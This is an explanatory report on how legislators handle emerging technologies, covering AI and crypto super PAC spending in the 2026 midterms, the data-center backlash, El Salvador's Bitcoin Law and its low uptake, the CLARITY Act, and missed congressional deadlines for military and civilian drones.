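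The jobs might also have come without the money. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center, reviewed the evidence in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. If a quarter of the firms in Slattery and Zidar's deals had needed persuading, each additional job would have cost about $475,000. At 2%, it would have cost about $5.9 million. The true cost is probably lower, since $178 million is far more than a typical incentive and should persuade more firms. But neither voters nor the governor can observe whether a particular factory would have come anyway.

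### People who need the technology

Some constituents want a technology soon because it could give them back their independence, which is a much better reason than local pride. Steve Mahan, the blind passenger whom Google sent through Austin in a self-driving car in 2015, was a former head of the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center in California. In a 2012 Google video, he said of losing his sight, "You lose your timing in life." When Google made the Austin ride public in December 2016, he called the car "a hope of independence" and said he wanted to be a member of the driving public again.

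California's draft rules of December 2015 would have shut Mahan out by requiring a licensed driver in every self-driving car, the safety rule that sounds most reasonable. Licensed drivers could have kept using their ordinary cars and would have lost only a convenience, while people who can't get a license would have lost the whole benefit. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics has estimated that 25.5 million Americans have disabilities that make travel difficult, and that 3.6 million of them don't leave home.

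In Wilson's terms these are concentrated benefits, and blind Americans have had national organizations to press for them since 1940. Builders have welcomed support from such groups, and the Foundation for Blind Children was a partner in the public education campaign that Waymo began in 2017. Much of the value of Mahan's independence is part of *v* in the earlier model, the benefit a builder can't charge for, so a legislator may have good reason to move faster on his behalf than a cautious builder would. Disabled people also want things that builders have been slow to supply. Wheelchair users need a ramp and space for the chair, and the ordinary cars that companies first converted into robotaxis had neither.

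Rural patients have a similar stake in medical software. Pew found in 2018 that rural Americans lived an average of 10.5 miles from the nearest hospital, compared with 4.4 miles for people in cities. But no organization speaks for them on AI as blind people's groups do on self-driving cars, so legislators tend to hear their case from hospitals, telehealth companies and other legislators. Their support is also less certain. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI, and even patients who live an hour from a specialist might prefer making the trip to relying on AI.

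Other people have just as direct a stake in delay. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks 24/7," he said.

### The crypto model of campaign money

Donors can reward a lawmaker for a position that few voters share. In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, according to a news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. It supported friendly candidates in both parties and heavily attacked a few opponents, including Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had chaired the banking committee. When he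 lost, the group announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." Its advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, which few voters cared about.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the group's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear that it can end their careers. If she is right, a legislator may support a crypto bill without receiving any money, to avoid being the group's next target.

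Leading the Future, a network of AI super PACs, copied the method. It shares a strategist with Fairshake and has a separate committee for each party, according to Citation Needed, White's tracker of technology money. When the network launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

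Builders also funded the other side through Public First, a rival network that supports stricter safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments wrote AI policy (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gifts on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the total from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million. The Center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, included donors who were paying to defeat each other's candidates in that total.

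The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the race accounted for about 42% of the networks' spending in that year's primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not send a supporter of light regulation to Washington. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia won on the same day after defying the White House over AI rules, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

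Leading the Future's advertisements suggest that its strategists doubted its cause would appeal to voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad for the Republican Chris Gober that praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and cited technology investment to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI. The ad's sponsor spent about $372,000 airing it, and Gober won the nomination.

### November 2026

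The crypto and AI industries spent most of their money on competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that their favored candidates had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the vote. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent more than $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

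Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 that were contested. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. It did better in primaries, where turnout is low and advertising goes further. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that went to the winning side. So even a lawmaker in a safe seat may have reason to fear such a group in the primary.

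The AI networks were more careful. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among close races, it spent the most to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Estimates of the AI money behind her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. The safety-minded network spent $600,000 in Colorado against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost, but an Alabama Republican it had helped win his primary lost in November. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

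These results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking the money. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, and groups trying to win close races often spend on candidates who are already in trouble. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has the same problem. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it scored as favorable to AI. Judging that figure would require knowing how many Republicans with such records won in equally close districts.

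### Data centers become a liability

For years, data centers were ideal projects for politicians to attract because they brought construction jobs and property taxes. States competed for them by offering sales tax exemptions. But the computers in these buildings use a lot of electricity, and a Politico survey summarized in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* measured how quickly support falls when households have to pay for it.

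| Condition | Support for a new data center nearby |
|---|---|
| No mention of bills | 37% |
| Energy bill rises by $5 a month | 23% |
| Energy bill rises by $50 a month | 12% |

Five dollars a month is $60 a year, three times the $20 in the tax-break example, and it comes with a bill every month. This raises *a*, the politician's share of the blame in the earlier model. The building is also in one place, so its neighbors bear much more of the burden than other people and have a reason to organize. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Data centers had moved from the first row of Wilson's table to the third.

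Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. In November 2025, Georgians angry about power prices voted two Republicans off the commission that regulates electric rates. In February 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new tax breaks for data centers, which the state had offered since 2019.

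By the fall, opposition had become a campaign theme. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, and said Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight promotes that message, so it has an interest in showing its success. But campaigns usually test advertisements on voters before paying to air them, and this many campaigns wouldn't have chosen the same theme if it had tested badly.

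On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and backed restrictions in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some of the measures were only advisory. Ohio had 21 of the 41. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them outright. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

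Texas Democrats made the tax breaks a campaign issue. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had asked her opponent for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. That is only about $100 per Texan, the kind of widely spread cost that Olson expected people to ignore, and it took a campaign to make them notice. Passing a repeal will be harder than calling for one, because the companies that benefit will still have lobbyists in Austin after the campaign.

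Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican whom Brown defeated, tried to change his position before the election. Brown's advertisements accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require, but it failed to pass. President Trump continued to support data centers and wrote in August that communities should reject them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

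In this case lawmakers had not moved faster than the builders, who wanted the tax breaks and the land. But the backlash shows how quickly lawmakers can go from being rewarded for speed to being punished for it once voters can see their own costs. Most technology that lawmakers rush is less visible. A town can vote against a building, but software that renews prescriptions needs no zoning permit and doesn't raise anyone's electric bill.

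## Crypto laws passed ahead of use

Jensen and Malesky found that voters credit a politician for courting a company even when the company goes elsewhere. A government can also court an industry by using its product before most of the public wants to. Cryptocurrency is well suited to this because a treasury can accept or buy digital coins without building anything, and by doing so the government shows investors that it is friendly to their business. Data on who used the coins afterward show whether the decision did more than send that signal.

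### El Salvador's Bitcoin Law

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no government or company issues. Computers around the world keep a shared public record of bitcoin payments, called a blockchain. In 2021 El Salvador, which had used the US dollar since 2001, became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, which ordinarily means creditors must accept it for debts.

President Nayib Bukele announced his plan to make bitcoin legal tender in El Salvador on a Saturday in June, in a recorded video for a bitcoin conference in Miami. The legislature received his bill late the following Tuesday and passed it within hours, with 62 of 84 votes, according to Forkast (2021). Bukele's party held a supermajority. DW's *El Salvador approves Bitcoin as legal tender* (2021) reported that opposition parties criticized the speed of the vote.

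Roy's *El Salvador's Bitcoin Law* published the law's 16 articles in English. Under Article 7, "every economic agent must accept bitcoin" from any customer who offers it, which goes further than legal tender usually does. Article 12 excused people who evidently lacked the technology. Article 8 required the state to offer a way to pay in bitcoin and convert it instantly into dollars, so a shopkeeper had to take bitcoin but didn't have to keep it. The law took effect ninety days after publication, and officials had to build a national payment system in that time.

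Since no company owns bitcoin, its builders are the programmers who maintain the software and the firms that sell services around it. One of those firms, Jack Mallers's Strike, had launched a payments app in El Salvador that spring and was working with the government on the plan. Mallers introduced Bukele's video in Miami. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the rival Ethereum network, objected in a Reddit comment that October. He wrote that forcing businesses to accept a particular cryptocurrency was "contrary to the ideals of freedom" that its supporters claimed to hold. He also thought it reckless to push bitcoin on millions of people with almost no attempt to educate them first.

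Buterin had a competing product, but his argument would apply equally to a law that forced shops to accept Ethereum's currency. On this evidence, El Salvador was ahead of some builders and allied with others. This is a little uncertain because Buterin wrote a month after the law took effect, when its problems were already visible.

Many of those problems involved Chivo, the government's digital wallet. The app let people hold and exchange bitcoin and dollars without fees, and the government gave each citizen who downloaded it $30 in bitcoin, nearly four days' minimum wage for a farm worker. On launch day, September 7, officials had to take Chivo offline to add server capacity. Over the next few weeks, Salvadorans complained that strangers had opened accounts with their identity numbers and taken the bonus.

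### Who used it

The government published little about the results. Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten ran their own survey, which they reported in *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*, a 2022 working paper that became an article in *Science* in 2023. Their interviewers visited 1,800 households across the country in February 2022. Telephone or online interviews would have missed many of the people the law was supposed to help, since about a third of adults had no mobile phone with internet access.

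| What respondents had done | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Heard of Chivo | 68% |
| Tried to download it | Just over 50% |
| Kept using it after spending the $30 | About 20% |
| Kept using it for payments in bitcoin | Under 10% |
| Paid taxes through it | 5% |
| Received bitcoin from abroad through it | 3% |

The 20% is a share of all adults, including those who never downloaded the app. NBER's *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender* reports that more than 60% of early downloaders had made no transactions after spending the bonus. El Salvador has about 4.3 million adults. If everyone who tried to download Chivo collected the bonus, the government gave away about $69 million, or about $78 for each adult who kept using the wallet and more than $160 for each who kept using it for bitcoin. These figures exclude the cost of waived fees and gasoline discounts.

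The mandate did little better among businesses. Alvarez and colleagues asked respondents who owned a firm, or knew how their employer took payments, and found that just over 20% of firms accepted bitcoin. The rest were breaking the law unless they qualified for the Article 12 exemption. Only 11.4% of firms had made any sales in bitcoin, close to the 13.9% that the country's chamber of commerce found in its own survey that month. Most firms with bitcoin sales converted the money into dollars, and 71% of them then withdrew it as cash.

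The most serious economic argument for the law is that it could solve a coordination problem. Nobody wants to hold a currency that shops refuse, and shops have no reason to accept one that nobody holds. A mandate and a bonus could get both sides to start at once, after which neither would need a push. Alvarez and colleagues found this kind of dependence. People whose close friends and relatives had all downloaded Chivo were about 25 percentage points more likely to have tried it than people with no close friends or relatives who had.

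Even so, use did not spread. Forty percent of downloads happened in September 2021, and there were virtually none in 2022. The median respondent said they would pay five cents to convert bitcoin into dollars, far less than exchanges charge. The researchers concluded that people would not use the wallet without the subsidies.

Technical faults in the Chivo app don't appear to explain why people stopped using it, since users who had problems were no more likely to have stopped than others. More than half of respondents said their main reason for avoiding bitcoin was that they didn't understand or trust it, while fewer than 10% mentioned its unstable price. The failures at launch may have added to that mistrust, but the survey could not separate their effect from doubts people already had.

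The law's preamble justified it on the grounds that roughly 70 percent of the population lacked access to traditional financial services. In the survey, people without bank accounts were less likely to know about Chivo, to download it, or to keep using it. The typical active user was a young, educated man who already had a bank account. Bukele had also promised cheaper transfers from relatives abroad, which provide more than 60 percent of some households' income. The central bank found that digital wallets carried only 1.45 percent of these transfers in March 2022.

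### How the mandate ended

Bukele won re-election by a huge margin in 2024, mainly because of his campaign against gangs. The pressure to change the law came from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty. In December, the IMF (2024) announced terms for a loan under which El Salvador would make accepting bitcoin voluntary for private businesses, collect taxes only in dollars, limit the public sector's dealings in bitcoin, and gradually withdraw from Chivo.

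The legislature amended the law in January 2025, and the IMF (2025) listed the change among the steps El Salvador had taken before the fund's board approved a 40-month loan of about $1.4 billion that February. The fund was worried about financial risk, but because few people used bitcoin, Bukele could give up the mandate without disrupting many businesses.

He kept bitcoin as a symbol, and the government's holdings have continued to grow. The Block's *El Salvador has not used public funds to accumulate bitcoin since June* (2026) reported that, according to documents El Salvador gave the IMF, the additions came from private donations. IMF staff had just reached a deal that would release about $140 million more, subject to board approval.

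### Ohio's tax website and the state reserves

Ohio had already tried a voluntary version on a much smaller scale. In November 2018 the state treasurer, Josh Mandel, opened OhioCrypto.com, where businesses could pay 23 kinds of state tax in bitcoin. Mandel was a longtime bitcoin enthusiast with less than two months left in office, and he launched the site without a vote in the legislature. BitPay, a payments company, took the bitcoin and passed dollars to the state, so Ohio avoided the risk of a falling price. The state could also advertise itself as the first to accept cryptocurrency for taxes.

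Fewer than ten businesses had used the site when Mandel's successor, Robert Sprague, suspended it in October 2019. Sprague questioned how Mandel had chosen BitPay, and the state's attorney general, Dave Yost, concluded that Ohio law required a competitive selection. Businesses also had little reason to use the site. They could pay in dollars, and American tax law treats bitcoin as property, so a business that pays a bill with coins that have risen in value owes tax on the gain. Article 5 of El Salvador's law removed that obstacle there, but Ohio's treasurer had no power to do the same.

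In 2025 several states also considered creating bitcoin reserves to hold as investments. New Hampshire Governor Kelly Ayotte signed a law in May that allows but does not require the treasurer to put up to 5% of certain public funds into precious metals and very large digital assets. Only bitcoin was then large enough to qualify. Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a bill that would have allowed the state to invest treasury and retirement money in cryptocurrency, calling cryptocurrency an untested investment. A few days later she signed a milder bill that lets Arizona keep unclaimed digital assets in their original form instead of selling them.

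Texas went furthest, creating a reserve and giving it $10 million. In November 2025 it became the first state to buy for such a reserve, with about $5 million of shares in a BlackRock fund that holds bitcoin. The $10 million is about 0.003% of the state's two-year budget of about $338 billion, so it can hardly change the state's finances, whatever happens to the price of bitcoin.

Lawmakers were not ahead of the industry in these cases. Anyone who owns bitcoin gains if governments start buying it, and the Satoshi Action Fund, an advocacy group, had promoted model reserve bills to the states. If a state loses money on bitcoin, the sellers keep the proceeds, so their loss (L in the earlier model) is close to zero.

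### The CLARITY Act

For a while, lawmakers seemed to be rushing ahead of a builder on the most important American crypto bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act. The House passed a version in 2025. In January 2026 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, withdrew its support for the Senate's draft, while senators and the White House wanted to go on.

The bill would divide oversight of crypto between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices stock markets, and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of the authority. Critics told NPR that the industry wanted the smaller agency to avoid scrutiny, but executives denied this (*A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026).

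Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, objected to the Senate bill's provisions on shares traded as digital tokens, decentralized finance (trading and lending through software without a bank or broker), the SEC's powers, and stablecoin rewards, according to The Block's *Coinbase pulled support for Senate crypto legislation* (2026). A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer holds dollars or similar assets to keep its value at one dollar. Congress had already barred issuers from paying interest on stablecoins, but exchanges could still reward customers for holding them. Banks wanted to end those rewards, and PaymentsJournal quoted their trade association's warning that the rewards would "siphon trillions from local lending."

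The rewards mattered most to Coinbase. Schwartz (2026), in *Why Coinbase split with Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto industry*, reported that stablecoins brought in $355 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly 20% of Coinbase's revenue. Other builders had less at stake. Chris Dixon, who runs Andreessen Horowitz's crypto funds, wrote that it was time to move the bill forward, and the head of the payments company Ripple expected the committee to resolve the disagreements.

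The dispute was over the bill's terms. Armstrong said he would rather have no bill than a bad one, but he never argued that stablecoins were unready or that the public needed more time. Coinbase was already selling the product and wanted to keep paying people to hold it. The lawmakers who opposed Coinbase wanted a stricter rule on those payments, which is the usual pattern.

Coinbase's later conduct supports this reading. The Block's *Coinbase again declines to support updated Clarity Act draft* reported that the company refused to back a second draft over the same issue. On May 1, Senators Thom Tillis and Angela Alsobrooks agreed on language that barred payments equivalent to bank interest but allowed rewards for using a platform. Armstrong then told the committee to "mark it up", meaning to debate and vote on the bill, according to The Block's *Coinbase says deal reached on Clarity Act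 stablecoin yield* (2026). The January draft had contained a similar exception, which the two senators later proposed narrowing. Coinbase seems to have regained roughly what it stood to lose, much like the bargaining builder described earlier.

On September 15, the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). By then Coinbase was lobbying for passage. Many Democrats thought the rules too lenient, and some objected that the bill would let President Trump add to the $1.4 billion he had made from crypto the year before. Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the industry's strongest Democratic supporters, privately urged colleagues to advance the bill and then voted against it, according to Sledge (2026),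 in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill*. She did so in a year when Fairshake was spending heavily on elections.

The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Back in January, Trump's crypto adviser Patrick Witt had warned companies that they would "hate a future Dem version even more." Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Coinbase's refusal may have used up months in which the bill could have passed, although the committee reportedly lacked the votes in January.

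## Drone deadlines set by Congress

El Salvador's Bitcoin Law gave officials a ninety-day deadline. The United States Congress also sets deadlines in its laws, usually for agencies and usually years ahead. Since 2000 it has set several for drones, which are aircraft or vehicles with nobody on board, and the government has missed most of them.

A legislature can write a deadline with almost no effort, and the sponsors get credit when the bill passes. The agency then has to find out whether the technology is safe enough, and its officials answer for any accident. If the agency misses the date, the sponsors can criticize it for being slow. Either way, the lawmaker's share of the blame (*a* in the earlier model) stays small.

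Congress's main drone deadlines have no "hammer", the lawyers' term for a clause that sets out what happens if an agency misses a deadline. Congress used one in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes by fixed dates. If the agency failed, companies could no longer bury the untreated waste. The SANDBOX Act would have a similar clause, which would treat an agency's silence as having no objection. Without a hammer, people harmed by a delay can ask a court to order the agency to act, but judges often allow more time.

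### One-third unmanned

In 2000, John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Defense Secretary William Cohen at a hearing that unmanned systems should replace a third of tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within ten years, Inside Defense reported. Warner said other committee members backed him.

Congress put the idea into section 220 of the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*, which President Clinton approved in October 2000. *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition* (Laird, 2009), a Navy laboratory paper, says that a third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force" were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Section 220 called these targets "a goal of the Armed Forces" and set no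 penalty for missing them, so they were not a mandate.

Warner gave two reasons in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000). The United States had just fought in Kosovo without a combat death, and he thought the public would never again accept casualties on the scale of Vietnam. He also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits. He conceded that the dates were "a challenge" but said somebody had to fire a shotgun "into the heavens to get somebody's attention." He cited stealth aircraft as a precedent, saying the Air Force had resisted them because another agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had developed them. He planned to give DARPA $200 million to $300 million for the new vehicles.

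The people who would build and buy the machines mostly agreed with him in public. Paul Hoeper, the Army's head of weapons buying, called the plan "a great idea" and said that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, although using them well would be hard. Boeing's chief executive, Philip Condit, thought engineers could develop the technology fairly quickly, but he worried about the cost of producing it in quantity while the Pentagon was also paying for three new fighter programs.

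These endorsements are weak evidence that the plan was feasible, because both men were discussing the plan of a chairman whose committee helped set their budgets. Boeing was already developing an unmanned combat aircraft and had little to lose from a missed deadline if the government paid for the work, so its *L* in the model was small. Condit's one reservation was also a request for more money.

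Engineers with less to gain were more doubtful. In a 2002 study for the Army, the National Research Council wrote that Congress had "mandated" the goal and asked when the technology would be ready. AFCEA, a military communications association, judged in its report on the study that autonomous ground vehicles were beyond existing technology, mainly because computers could not interpret their surroundings well enough. According to *ARMY DRONES IN DISARRAY* (2003), the council found the Army's programs uncoordinated and short of money, and expected no working ground drones until the end of the decade unless the programs changed.

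The Navy had a different problem with the 2010 goal because its strike aircraft fly from ships. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) pointed out how hard it would be to land an unmanned 20,000-pound jet on a carrier. The X-47B, the test aircraft built for this purpose, first landed on one in 2013, three years after the deadline, and the Navy never put it into service.

In 2010 every American bomber still carried a crew. By 2012 nearly a third of American military aircraft were unmanned, but most were small reconnaissance drones, including models that soldiers launch by hand. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had asked for these small drones, which section 220 did not cover.

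The ground goal failed more completely. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, said the Army would fall well short of the target, which she called "pretty aggressive", too expensive and technically too difficult. Thousands of ground robots did reach Iraq, but they inspected and disposed of bombs rather than replacing tanks. Planned spending also fell far short of the goal. Laird reports that aircraft would take 93% of the roughly $4 billion planned for unmanned systems in 2010, leaving about $280 million for land and sea systems.

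Warner faced no visible consequences for the failure. He retired from the Senate in January 2009, before either date arrived. *senators love robots* (2006), on Military.com, had already remarked that "nobody expected it to happen, literally." Congress responded to slow progress with a law for fiscal 2007 that also required the Pentagon to prefer unmanned systems in new programs, and to certify that an unmanned system couldn't do the job before developing one with a crew. In the year of the second deadline, Government Executive (2015) found senators still enthusiastic about military drones.

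The goal did have one important result outside the Army. DARPA gave the 2015 target as a reason for its Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. In March 2004 no entrant got farther than about 7 miles along the 142-mile course, and nobody won the $1 million prize. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Sebastian Thrun, whose later lecture inspired Jeff Brandes in Florida, led the winning team from Stanford. DARPA paid only for success, so it risked little prize money and the teams bore the cost of failing. Congress had authorized such prizes in 1999, before section 220, so the race might have happened without the goal.

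By 2026 the Pentagon was asking for more money than Congress would give. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted nearly $55 billion for a single group working on autonomous systems. More than $53 billion of that depended on a special budget bill that leading Senate appropriators opposed. House appropriators had approved only the other $1 billion.

### Safe integration by September 2015

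Civilian drones were a harder case because they would share the sky with passenger planes. In 2012 most companies couldn't fly them commercially without individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That year, Congress gave the agency 17 tasks in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, including issuing a final rule on small drones by August 2014 and achieving the "safe integration" of civilian drones into American airspace by September 30, 2015.

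In February 2014 the Transportation Department's inspector general, Scovel (2014), told a House committee that the FAA had concluded it would miss the 2015 deadline. His office published *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2014) after the leaders of the committees responsible for aviation asked it to investigate.

The audit identified two unsolved technical problems. Pilots must look out for other aircraft and steer clear of them, but a drone has no pilot on board, and no mature technology could do this automatically. Drones also lose their radio links to the ground. In 2010 the Navy lost contact with an unmanned helicopter, which flew into the restricted airspace around Washington. A committee of government and industry experts had worked for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards.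 In an FAA simulation of small and medium-sized airports, adding four drones significantly affected safety and controllers' workload.

Management made these problems worse. The FAA had finished 2 of 12 planned safety assessments, and its drone office was understaffed. The Defense Department, the largest user of drones, was reluctant to share detailed operating data. The FAA's drone research budget was $4.2 million in 2013 and $8.6 million in 2014, which was very little for a problem experts had failed to solve in nine years. Congress also added to the delay. It had just ordered a study of privacy, and FAA officials blamed privacy concerns for holding up the small-drone rule.

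The deadlines sped up some paperwork. The FAA moved applications from public agencies online and said approvals could take as few as 60 days, down from more than 200. By June 2014 it had completed nine of the 17 tasks, most of them late. These were mainly plans, selections and procedures, which an agency can finish by working faster, while collision avoidance depended on technology that nobody had invented yet.

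### The contest for test sites

One of the 17 tasks was to choose six drone test sites. Twenty-five applicants from 24 states submitted proposals, and in December 2013 the FAA chose sites run from Alaska, Nevada, New York, North Dakota, Texas and Virginia. States competed much as they did for self-driving cars, except that a federal agency picked the winners, which limited how far any state could loosen its rules to attract companies.

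Congress provided no money for the drone test sites, and the FAA said that was why it could not tell them what to research. The first site opened in April 2014, more than a year late. In 2015, auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, counted only about 195 flights at five of the sites. Site officials told the auditors they didn't know what research the FAA needed.

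Mark Warner, the Democrat who succeeded John Warner (no relation) in the Senate, said in June 2015 that Virginia was "uniquely poised to benefit" from the industry, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Applauds Virginia Unmanned Systems Commission* (2015). A month later, a NASA aircraft and small drones from the start-up Flirtey delivered medical supplies to a free clinic in rural Wise County. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Applauds Success of FAA-Approved Drone Delivery of Medical Supplies* (2015) called it "a win for Virginia's test site." The delivery was useful, but it was a single demonstration, and it took place ten weeks before the date by which Congress had wanted drones throughout the national airspace.

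### What companies and pilots wanted

The drone industry wanted the 2012 deadlines, and its trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), lobbied for the drone provisions. In a slide presentation published by the news site Republic Report, AUVSI said that House drafters had often taken its suggestions word for word. In 2013 it forecast that each year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion, though it had reason to choose a high figure.

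Amazon was impatient too. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in December 2013 that drone deliveries might be four or five years away, and in 2015 the company complained to senators that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the design was already obsolete. Bezos had also been too optimistic, as Amazon's first American customers didn't receive drone deliveries until late 2022.

The strongest objections came from pilots, who would share the air with drones but did not sell them. In December 2014 the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, told a House subcommittee not to let pressure for speed rush a process that should be about safety. That month Hampton (2014), who had signed the inspector general's audit, urged the FAA to speed up its rules for small drones. These positions are compatible because small drones flying low and in sight of their operators avoid most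 of the hard problems.

In June 2016, almost two years late, the FAA finished its Part 107 rule, which allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, generally below 400 feet and within the operator's sight. Operators had to rely on their own eyes because the technology to replace them was not yet available. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) reports that nearly half a million people had earned a Part 107 certificate by 2026. A 2014 audit had cited an FAA forecast of about 7,500 active drones within five years. The agency had mainly expected larger drones, but the market grew out of cheap small ones that neither Congress nor the FAA had planned for.

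Congress was looser than much of the industry on one point, the regulation of hobby drones. At the request of hobbyists, the 2012 Act barred the FAA from writing rules for model aircraft flown for fun under a club's safety guidelines. Drones sold in shops fell under the same clause, and in 2017 a federal court used it to strike down the FAA's registration requirement for hobby drones. Commercial operators wanted to fly over crowds and beyond their own sight, but security agencies wouldn't accept that until they could identify each drone's owner.

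In March 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that made most of the world's small drones, proposed that drones broadcast an identifying number and their location. AUVSI and other industry groups, together with the pilots' union, asked Congress to repeal the hobby exemption, which it did in 2018. The FAA issued an identification rule in 2021. The agency's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) lists the rule as a milestone because it allows "more advanced operations."

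The companies had business reasons as well as caution for wanting identification rules. DJI could meet a broadcast rule more easily than many rivals, and operators had to accept identification to get looser rules later. But they were asking for a restriction that Congress had prevented the FAA from imposing, and hobbyists, not builders, had asked for the exemption.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

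A drone that must stay in its operator's sight can't deliver many packages or inspect a long pipeline. Section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 therefore ordered the FAA to write rules for flights beyond the visual line of sight. The agency had four months to propose a rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the FAA missed the September 2024 date and published its proposal, called Part 108, on August 7, 2025.

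The period for issuing a final rule began only when the FAA proposed a rule, so the agency's late proposal also pushed back the final deadline. If it had made the proposal on time, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. It was instead due on December 7, 2026, so the FAA could meet the legal deadline and still be almost 11 months behind the original schedule.

President Trump tried to shorten the wait with an executive order in June 2025. It gave the FAA 30 days to propose the rule and called for a final one within 240 days, or by about February 1, 2026. It also required a plan for integrating civilian drones by that month, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. The proposal came out a month after the order. The White House's regulatory office began reviewing the final rule on July 10, 2026, and was still reviewing it on December 3.

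| Source of the deadline | What was due | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 defense act | A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2010 | All bombers still had crews |
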